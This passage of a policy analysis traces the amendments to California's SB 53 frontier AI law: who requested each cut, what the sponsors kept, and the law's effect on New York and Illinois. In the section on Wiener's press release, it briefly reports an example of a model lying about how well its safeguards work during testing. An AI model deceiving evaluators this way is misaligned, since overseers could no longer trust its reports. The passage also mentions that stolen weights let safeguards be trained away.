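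The July letter and the September text match most closely in the definition of catastrophic risk. As printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the letter gave six examples of things to exclude, including public data, "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation" (presumably a slip for federal operations). The September text excluded all three. The associations had also objected to the phrases "assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention", and neither phrase remained.

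The industry associations that requested the exclusion for public information also quoted the Working Group's advice on marginal risk in their letter. Wiener could therefore have accepted the request because industry wanted it, because the experts recommended it, or for both reasons.

The changes to release reports match the associations' requests nearly as closely. The associations wanted developers to rely on existing model cards and to provide only a high-level summary of their tests and any third-party involvement. The September text includes most of this, though it also requires some basic facts about each model. That month, the associations thanked Wiener for this change and for the reduced detail in safety frameworks.

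The associations suggested, without formally proposing it, that a yearly review by a legislative committee might keep the definition up to date better than rulemaking by the Attorney General. The September text kept the yearly review but assigned it to the Department of Technology, which reports to the Legislature. This left elected lawmakers to decide whom the law covers, which was the associations' main point.

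### Where the changes went further than the requests

In July the associations objected to counting contractors as employees because it could confuse the legal distinction between the two. They suggested protecting "covered persons" instead, a category that would include both. The September text removed contractors from the definition of employee but did not adopt the "covered persons" category, so contractors lost protection that the associations' proposal would have preserved.

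The associations may have wanted more than they asked for in that paragraph. In the same letter, they worried that a large group of people could abuse the whistleblower rules and said they were still exploring ways to prevent this. Someone may later have asked privately for contractors to lose protection altogether. But the public request explains only a change of wording, not the removal of their protection.

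The reporting rule for model weights was also narrowed after a trade group objected. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to the Appropriations Committee on 21 August that the July text would require a report even if an employee briefly gained access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changed nothing.

An exemption for harmless internal mistakes would have resolved that objection, but the September requirement of death or injury also exempts most thefts. The alliance presumably welcomed this broader change, since it had complained that the whole definition of a critical safety incident was vague, but it did not ask for a physical harm requirement in its letter.

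### What the associations did not get

The three associations wanted an explicit limit on a developer's responsibility once someone else modifies its model. For example, a company might download a freely available model, remove its safeguards and build a product that injures someone. The associations argued that the original developer could not monitor or report incidents in a system it did not control. The September text contains no such limit.

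They also failed to get a flexible reporting deadline. In September they repeated their complaint that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, but did not mention the new right to amend a report.

On penalties, the associations asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation, but the final text dropped even the 30 days in the July committee version. The associations were still asking for 60 days in September, and no public statement describes a trade, though industry may have accepted one flat limit in exchange for a much lower maximum fine.

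In their September letter, the associations also opposed separate whistleblower rules for AI companies, arguing that existing law protects people who report illegal conduct. They objected in particular to the phrase "specific and substantial danger", which they considered subjective. The phrase raised the bar for whistleblowers, but the associations did not request it in their July letter, and its origin is unknown.

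These refusals suggest that industry didn't simply dictate the September text. They don't show that Wiener resisted on every point that mattered to companies, because the associations may have cared more about detailed disclosure and audits than about a 60-day cure period.

### Who wanted the $500 million line

The increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million is the hardest of the large changes to attribute. CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA opposed using a developer's size to decide whom to regulate. They cited the Working Group's warning that small companies could build powerful models, which gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Raising the threshold went in the opposite direction.

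The other trade groups did not request it in their letters either. The Business Software Alliance described the $100 million threshold without objecting to it. Chamber of Progress complained in July about a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which was part of SB 1047 but not of SB 53. The Consumer Technology Association also criticised measuring computing by cost, though SB 53 measured it by number of operations.

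The associations' complaint about size may have worked better as an argument against the bill than as a request. If the Legislature had accepted it, start-ups with dangerous models would have had the same duties as large companies. That would have suited some large companies, which would otherwise face costs that smaller rivals avoid. The July letter mentions "competing viewpoints in industry" and warns legislators against "granting competitive advantages", so the associations knew that their members, or companies across the industry, disagreed about parts of the bill.

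A higher threshold helps developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, along with their investors. It does nothing for Google or Meta, which earn far more. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt "Little Tech". But neither firm asked for the new figure in SB 53 in any public letter.

At the September rehearing, Dixon asked whether dangerous developers could stay below the threshold. Wiener explained that he did not want start-ups, which had fewer resources, to have the same obligations as "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI". The privacy committee had added a $100 million threshold in July for the same reason, which does not explain why that figure was too low.

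Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, attributed a move away from more detailed disclosure partly to the technology industry. The report may be relevant because the September text requires less disclosure from developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, but it concerns how much developers must disclose, not who chose the threshold. The Appropriations Committee announced the $500 million figure a week before the bill had lighter requirements for developers below it.

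The source of the new figure is therefore unknown. The September tier for smaller developers moved the bill slightly towards the associations' position on size, because it gave some duties to companies that the August text had left out. The associations did not acknowledge this in their September letter, where they described the bill as covering only companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

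### Who wanted the audits removed

The July letters predate the audit clause, but two letters from August object to it.

On 12 August the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, asked Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills if they reached him unchanged. It had "major concerns" about the audits and said that their feasibility, scope and privacy risks had already been a problem in SB 1047. It argued that the new clause showed SB 53 "has moved in the wrong direction".

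The Business Software Alliance argued against the audits more fully nine days later in its letter to Wicks, the chair of the Appropriations Committee. It called them premature, even with a 2030 start date, because there were no agreed professional standards like those in accounting. It also argued that an auditor would struggle to check compliance with a protocol based on the bill's vague definitions. The alliance preferred that companies assess their risks internally and follow voluntary federal guidance.

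The alliance's second objection was that auditors might need to see trade secrets, customers' personal information or the AI system itself, any of which could leak. It also said the bill offered "no protection" for confidential information in the summary that an auditor would send to the Attorney General. That claim was overstated, since the summaries were exempt from the public records law, but the July text did not let a company remove secrets before the auditor sent the summary.

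This letter documents the request to remove the audits, and eight days later Wicks announced that her committee had removed them. The sponsors are unlikely to have asked for this change, since Encode (2025) and its allies had written to Wicks on 7 August to support the bill as amended in July, when it included the audits.

It is less clear who decided to cut the audits. The committee discusses the bills on its suspense file privately, and the results sheet gives no reason for the cut. Newsom could also have asked for it, since the Consumer Technology Association had raised the audits with him directly. His 2024 veto message offers little support for that theory, because it mainly criticised how SB 1047 selected models, not its audits.

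### The AI companies

OpenAI made its best-known request to Newsom, not to Wiener. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked the governor to treat a frontier developer as complying with California's rules if it joined a similar framework elsewhere. His examples were the European Union's code of practice for AI and a safety agreement with a federal agency.

Transformer pointed out that most frontier developers other than Meta had already signed the European code, which required safety frameworks and model cards but did not require developers to publish them in full. If California had accepted Lehane's proposal, OpenAI could have complied with SB 53 without publishing a complete framework.

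The September text included only a small part of the idea, letting developers follow a designated federal standard for incident reports. OpenAI's letter was probably a source of this option. Signing the European code does not excuse a developer from any of SB 53's duties.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted that OpenAI was mainly interested in consistent rules. He said the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and he suspected it simply wanted fewer bills.

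Anthropic had more direct contact with Wiener. It gave his office "technical assistance", and its co-founder Jack Clark said after the signing that the company had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Neither statement identifies any wording that Anthropic proposed or asked him to remove.

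Anthropic was not among the bill's registered supporters in July. Its support letter describes confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, which appeared only in the September text, so it was endorsing the narrower bill. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would turn practices it already followed into legal duties for its competitors as well. It could therefore support the bill with little change to its practices, but this does not establish that it requested the cuts.

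Google took no public position before the signing. Meta called the law "a positive step" afterwards. Both belonged to trade associations that opposed the bill, according to Gizmodo, and OpenAI belonged to the Business Software Alliance. Large companies could therefore stay neutral in public while their associations objected. That may partly answer Dixon's question about why the platforms had taken no position, though a trade association does not necessarily speak for every member on every point.

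The number of registered opponents rose from six in July to nine in September, even though the bill had become much weaker. The new opponents included the Business Software Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association, which had both written their letters before the cuts. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. By comparison, 165 companies and organisations had registered against SB 1047, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

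Companies and investors were also preparing to spend on elections. In August 2025, Meta launched a political committee in California. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future. Transformer, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections over the previous year. This spending gave politicians a reason to avoid a fight with the industry, but no available evidence links it to a particular edit.

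### The governor's office

Newsom could influence SB 53 without writing a formal request. He had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and could veto this one, so even an informal warning from his staff would have mattered. After Newsom signed the law, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, also said her group had worked with Newsom on it.

The choice of agencies is the strongest evidence that the administration influenced particular provisions. Incident reports and the review of definitions moved from the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately, to OES and the Department of Technology, which both answer to the governor. A legislator would normally consult the governor's office before requiring these agencies to build a reporting system and carry out reviews, so the administration probably helped design this arrangement.

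Saving money is a weaker explanation, because moving the work reduced the Department of Justice's burden without clearly saving the state money. In August, the department told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would need extra funding to cover the bill's costs. But the committee later estimated that the bill would cost OES low millions of dollars a year and the Department of Technology possibly hundreds of thousands, according to figures reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Department of Justice would also still have some expenses.

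In July, the privacy committee's staff expressed doubts about sending urgent reports to the Attorney General, and those doubts are a stronger alternative explanation for the move to OES.

Newsom said little about the negotiations in his signing statement. He praised the law for protecting residents while "pressing the federal government to act on national standards", and said separately that it balanced safety with the growth of the AI industry. His emphasis on national standards is weak evidence that he asked for the option to follow federal reporting rules, because a governor might say the same about almost any state technology law signed before Congress had acted.

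Wiener's office declined to say who made individual edits, and the governor's records may not show it either. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, quoted Newsom's legal affairs secretary as saying that the office's emails are automatically deleted after 90 days unless someone saves them or a lawsuit requires keeping them. If that schedule applied in 2025, an ordinary email from 5 September would have been deleted in early December, about two months after Newsom signed SB 53. The magazine also reported that state law largely shields the governor's records from disclosure.

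### The evidence for each change

The table includes grades for the thirteen changes on the committee's list and adds two changes that the list omits. "Documented" means that the request is on record, but not necessarily the reason Wiener or the Appropriations Committee accepted it.

| Change | Who appears to have asked | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No independent audits | Consumer Technology Association and Business Software Alliance | Documented |
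| $500 million revenue line | No known request | Unknown |
| No duties for most smaller models | July letter objected to covering foundation models broadly, but also wanted risky small models covered | Probable |
| No rulemaking by the Attorney General | CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA; administration probably involved in choosing the new agency | Documented |
| Narrower definitions | CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA; Business Software Alliance on cyberattacks | Documented |
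| New exemptions | CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA, except for lost equity value | Documented |
| Simpler frameworks and reports | CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA | Documented |
| Actual harm required for some incidents | Business Software Alliance, for harmless access to weights only | Documented in part |
| Good-faith exemption | CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA, who wanted a broader one | Documented |
| Lower maximum fine | No known request before the change | Unknown |
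| No protection for contractors | CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA, who suggested a milder change | Documented in part |
| Preemption of local rules | No known request | Unknown |
| Confidential summaries on internal use | Trade associations, through general complaints about disclosure | Probable |
| Incident reports to OES | Administration | Probable |
| Option to follow federal reporting rules | OpenAI, perhaps through the governor's office | Probable |

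It is surprising that no request for lower fines has been found, since the cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million is one of the most widely reported concessions. The July letter could not discuss the amount because the bill's text still left it blank. The August letters from the Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Alliance discussed SB 53 without mentioning its fines. Companies benefited from the lower maximum and may well have asked for it in private, but the administration or the Appropriations Committee could also have proposed it.

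Every documented request on the list came from a trade association, partly because associations write to committees, whose staff print the letters, while a governor's aide can telephone the bill's author and leave no public record. The evidence would look much the same if Newsom's office had also wanted several of these changes.

Industry and the administration may not have been separate sources of pressure. OpenAI and the Consumer Technology Association took their objections to Newsom in August, while Wiener was trying to persuade him to sign. If the governor's staff then raised the same points with Wiener, each change would have addressed the concerns of both industry and the administration.

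## What the sponsors kept and how they defended the trade

A provision can survive a negotiation because its backers refused to give it up, or because nobody tried to remove it. The sponsors can fairly be said to have held firm on a provision if it stayed in SB 53 and either opponents had objected to it in writing or a sponsor had publicly called it essential. The written objections are better evidence, because a sponsor can call a provision essential even when nobody opposes it.

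| Provision | Opponents' written objection | Did the sponsors hold firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Public framework, with a duty to follow it | Too detailed; companies should not have to justify redactions | Yes, with less detail |
| Incident reports | The 15-day deadline was inflexible | Yes on the deadline, no on which incidents count |
| Whistleblower chapter | Existing law was enough | Yes, for fewer people |
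| State oversight of internal use | Quarterly summaries were unnecessary | Yes, but the public lost access |
| Fines without a right to cure | Companies should get 60 days to fix a violation | Yes, but no sponsor is known to have fought for it |
| CalCompute | None known | Nobody seriously contested it |

### Provisions that survived an objection

The duty to publish and follow a safety framework passes the test most clearly. Billen of Encode told the Assembly's privacy committee on 11 September 2025 that many companies had already promised basic safety testing and transparency. According to the CalMatters transcript, he said SB 53 would be the first law to "actually hold them accountable to those promises". OpenAI wanted membership of other frameworks to count as compliance, and the trade associations wanted to withhold confidential material without explaining each redaction, but neither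 request succeeded.

Wiener later made this duty sound weaker than it is. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* in October 2025, he said that a company with no safety policy would only have to say so, and that he expected embarrassment to keep most companies from doing that (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). But the statute requires every large frontier developer to write a framework and comply with it. His description better fits the individual subjects the framework must address, because a developer that does little about one of them can apparently say so. He also said that developers below the revenue threshold must publish a summary of their safety policy, but their short reports need not cover safety at all.

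Encode claims some credit for the rules on internal use. *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped pass America's landmark AI safety laws* (2026), a summary of an interview with Encode's founder, says the group negotiated the inclusion of models that companies use internally. Those rules were already in Wiener's text of 8 July, so Encode probably won them before the public bargaining began. In September the trade associations attacked the quarterly schedule for sending summaries to OES, but the schedule stayed.

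The associations objected most broadly to the whistleblower chapter, because they wanted no separate rules for AI companies. In a letter printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that federal laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protect employees who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects people who report corporate fraud, however, and in the same paragraph the associations called SB 53's nearly identical phrase inherently subjective. The chapter survived, but it no longer covered contractors or most staff outside safety roles.

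The associations asked for a more flexible deadline for incident reports but did not ask the Legislature to abolish the reports, so the reporting requirement was never in much danger. The sponsors kept it, along with the threatened deadline, but the list of reportable incidents shrank.

Senator Scott Wiener's press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2025), issued after the bill passed, overstated what the bill still required. It gave "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as an example of what companies must report, but under the final text they usually do not have to report a threat that has not yet hurt anyone. The release had better grounds for calling the rule on deceptive AI systems a world first. In its example, a developer catches a model lying about how well its safeguards work "during routine testing". Wiener's office evidently did not think the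 exemption for certain evaluations covered testing in general.

The lack of a right to cure is a doubtful victory. It passes the test, but it may have been only a by-product of dropping the tiered fines in the July text.

### CalCompute

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spent her testimony on CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. She called a public cloud "critical to building AI infrastructure in the state", which meets the weaker half of the test. But she also said that CalCompute had nearly universal support in both years and that the section had not changed since the committee last voted on it. Bauer-Kahan called CalCompute the one piece everyone should agree on. None of the trade associations' published objections concerned it. Wiener said on the podcast that CalCompute and the whistleblower rules were the least controversial parts of SB 1047.

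Olle focused on who can afford to do AI research. She told the committee that Stanford had about 300 of the specialised chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. New York's public equivalent, Empire AI, already served more than 200 researchers. She also cited the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog that had made a public computing resource its top recommendation on AI.

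CalCompute was easy to agree on partly because SB 53 only requires a plan for it. The act creates a 14-member consortium of academics, union representatives, public-interest groups and technical experts, which must deliver the plan by 1 January 2027, but only if the Legislature provides money. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, asked Wiener whether the state could afford a useful cluster when a single training run might soon cost billions of dollars. Wiener conceded that funding was unsolved but said that the act got the state's "foot in the door". More than one University of California campus had offered to host the cluster. Transformer called the plan "likely unfeasible".

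Economic Security California Action gave up little in the September bargain because its main priority survived unchanged. Encode and the Secure AI Project had more concessions to justify.

### The case for accepting the cuts

The sponsors did not claim that SB 53 would require much that was new. In TechCrunch's *California's new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don't have to clash* (2025), Billen said that companies already did what the bill asked, such as testing their models for safety and releasing model cards, but that such laws mattered because some companies were starting to "skimp in some areas". A company that keeps testing while its rivals cut back loses time and money. If the law binds all of them, none gains by breaking its promises, as long as someone can detect it.

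Events in 2026 support Billen's worry. KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were weakening or abandoning promises to pause development if their models neared certain danger thresholds. Billen's remedy is limited because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company remove promises from it.

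Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project defended the law as "evidence-generating policy". He told the San Francisco Public Press that with AI "we don't really know what the harms are going to be", so the state should first collect information and use it to target later rules. This is a good argument for a transparency law, and it has support outside the safety movement. In a comparison of state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, Bailey called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

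This argument is a weaker defense of the September amendments, many of which reduced the evidence that the law would generate. Woodside himself told the same outlet that someone who steals a model's weights and fully controls them can train its safeguards away. The final text does not require a developer to report such a theft until someone is hurt.

Billen and others also compared AI with social media, which spread for years before lawmakers acted. More than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom that children would be safer if "basic guardrails like this" had existed when social media began, KQED reported. The comparison works as a warning about delay but may have misled some readers about what SB 53 covers. Wiener told the committee that cases of chatbots encouraging children to kill themselves "may or may not fall into the definitions", and one death would be far below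 the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

The sponsors also argued that a vetoed bill protects nobody. Wiener had learned this from SB 1047. He said on the podcast that polls had put support for that bill at nearly 80 percent, including one that supporters and opponents ran together, but Newsom vetoed it anyway. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for harm if they skipped safety testing. That approach "didn't fly", so SB 53 became a transparency law.

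It is unclear how much the sponsors had to give up to avoid a second veto. After the Appropriations Committee removed the audits but before the 5 September amendments, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that he was about 75 percent confident Newsom would sign SB 53. If Ball was right, the bill already had good odds with its fuller disclosures, $10 million maximum fine and protection for contractors. But he may have expected further amendments, and one outsider's estimate is weak evidence of what Newsom's staff were telling Wiener. Transformer also wrote that investors close to the governor, such as Ron Conway, might persuade him that the new bill was too much like the old one.

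A veto can also help later legislation. Revanur says SB 1047's failure made SB 53 possible because it introduced legislators to the subject, built a coalition and led Newsom to convene the experts whose advice shaped the new bill. A second veto might have had similar effects, especially after the hacking incidents of summer 2026 made the risks easier to see. But it would have left California without incident reports or binding frameworks in the meantime. A former OpenAI employee estimated to Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. If its veto delayed policy that long, the sponsors had good reason to avoid another.

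### Criticism from allies and reporters

Transformer made the sharpest criticism before the bill passed. The Working Group had urged the state to "trust but verify", but Transformer argued that without audits the enforcement was more "trust" than "verify". Catching a company that broke its own safety policy would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Transformer said the bill's other main effect would be to make a handful of companies publish documents that most of them already shared. It did see one indirect benefit, which was that published policies could help a jury decide what counts as reasonable care in a later lawsuit over harm from a model.

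The charge about verification is harder to answer. Billen told the committee that the last round of amendments brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations. Some of them did, such as the focus on risks beyond those of older technology. But the group had also recommended third-party evaluation, and by the time Billen spoke, the bill had lost its audits, most of its disclosures about outside evaluators and its protection for contractors who test models.

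Alexandra Tsalidis, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told the San Francisco Public Press that any theft of model weights should be "a huge, huge red flag for authorities", and she preferred New York's bill on this point. She was less critical of the fines. She said companies think in transactions, so even a small penalty is enough for them to see that the rule is real.

The same article calculated that a $1 million fine for a disaster with 50 victims comes to $20,000 a life. The figure is misleading because SB 53's fines punish breaches of the act and don't set a price for deaths. Victims can still sue under other laws.

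These critics were more interested in strengthening the bill than in defeating it. The committee's September list of registered supporters includes the Future of Life Institute, Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network, which later criticised the whistleblower cuts. Some of the listed positions may have been out of date, so the list may overstate how satisfied these groups were with the final text.

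Revanur has since conceded part of the criticism. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, she called the California and New York laws "first steps". She said she could see how "a sceptic could dismiss their impact on the margin", because many companies already wrote safety plans voluntarily. She thinks the real gain is that well-resourced states are building offices and expertise they could use quickly if the federal government fails to act.

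That reply shifts the defence from what the law requires to what it prepares the state to do. It is plausible, since OES now has a reporting channel and a reason to hire people who understand frontier models. But this new capacity was of little use in July 2026, when, according to state officials, the first major incident fell outside the reporting rules.

### The view that the final text still went too far

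Industry groups still disliked the bill after winning most of their requests on definitions and disclosure. Ahmad Thomas, chief executive of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, responded to the signing by promising to work against "undue burdens" on innovative companies. Transformer reported that companies were privately complaining about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

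Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that "some of these folks are just never going to be happy." The main trade associations did keep opposing the bill after each round of cuts, but some of their remaining complaints were reasonable, such as that the bill set no lower maximum fine for minor mistakes.

The podcast hosts raised deeper objections. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, argued that rules on how companies build frontier models affect the whole country and may belong to Congress. Wiener answered that states can set conditions for companies that do business with their residents. He was not willing to wait for Congress, which still had no data privacy law seven years after California passed one. (He agreed that a good federal law would be better than 50 different state ones.)

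Rozenshtein asked whether SB 53 might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, governments can generally require businesses to disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, but an assessment of whether a model could cause a catastrophe is arguably neither factual nor uncontroversial. Wiener replied that if safety disclosures were unconstitutional, the financial reports that companies file for investors would be too. His reply answers the broadest version of the objection but is less persuasive about speculative risks. SB 53 reduces the legal risk by mainly requiring companies to describe their own work.

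### How they judged the bargain in 2026

In October 2025 Wiener predicted "pretty good compliance" and thought the most likely disputes would be over redactions. The 2026 disputes were instead over ambiguous frameworks and unreportable incidents. After the OpenAI hack, Wiener and Calvin both said SB 1047 would have served the state better, but neither is known to have disowned SB 53.

Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Newsom, responded to critics by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That description fits the July text better than the enacted law, because the July text would have given the Attorney General rulemaking power.

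Encode has returned to audits more visibly than to any other lost provision. Calvin raised them after the hack, and the summary of Revanur's interview cites Illinois's adoption of audits as proof that standards keep rising. California's 2026 audit laws set up part of an auditing system but don't require anyone to use it. The sponsors have no known comparable public campaign for the other lost provisions, such as protection for contractors, the $10 million fine or reports of stolen weights. OpenAI, once an opponent, made the most specific public request to widen SB 53's incident rules.

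Encode may have reasons to be selective about which conflicts it pursues. In 2025, after the group filed a court brief against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin, and a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home during dinner. Revanur then had to decide how forcefully to respond to a company that Encode would be negotiating with for years. She has also spent much of her effort defending the state laws from Congress, where some members want to override them. She credits a coalition that includes conservatives, bereaved mothers and Hollywood actors with preventing this so far.

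Wiener will not be in Sacramento to carry any amendments. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* (2026) reported that he joined other lawmakers in September 2026 in calling for frontier companies to slow down, and that he won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November. Newsom's deadline for signing that year's bills passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Another legislator and another governor would therefore have to restore anything from the July text.

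### A floor or a ceiling for other states

Wiener told the committee that passing SB 53 would "send a very, very loud signal around the country". The sponsors hoped other states would start from California's law and add to it. The risk was that those states would instead treat its compromises as the most a state could reasonably ask.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 contained any transparency rules, so California did not inspire the original bill. When the San Francisco Public Press compared the two bills that September, New York's looked tougher. It set fines of up to $30 million, let officials read most redacted passages in safety plans, and required reports of some incidents that raised the risk of serious harm without causing it.

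In December, New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, the same maximum as in SB 53. Governor Hochul faced many of the same companies and arguments as Newsom, so she might have cut the fines anyway. But California's law, signed less than three months earlier, gave her an obvious number to choose. The compromise on fines therefore looks more like a ceiling for other states, and it may have weakened penalties outside California. If SB 53 had kept its $10 million maximum, New York's legislators would have had a stronger case for keeping theirs.

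New York relaxed its requirements only partway toward California's, keeping its shorter deadline for incident reports and a higher maximum fine for repeat violations.

Illinois went further than either state. Its AI Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires third-party audits of frontier developers, according to CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs and Trump Lifts Export Controls* (2026). This is the best evidence for Revanur's claim that each state's law makes the next one easier to pass. The few companies that build frontier models are likely to fall under both the Illinois and California laws, so the Illinois audits would provide some of the outside scrutiny that SB 53's sponsors gave up, although California's Attorney General would have no automatic right to the results.
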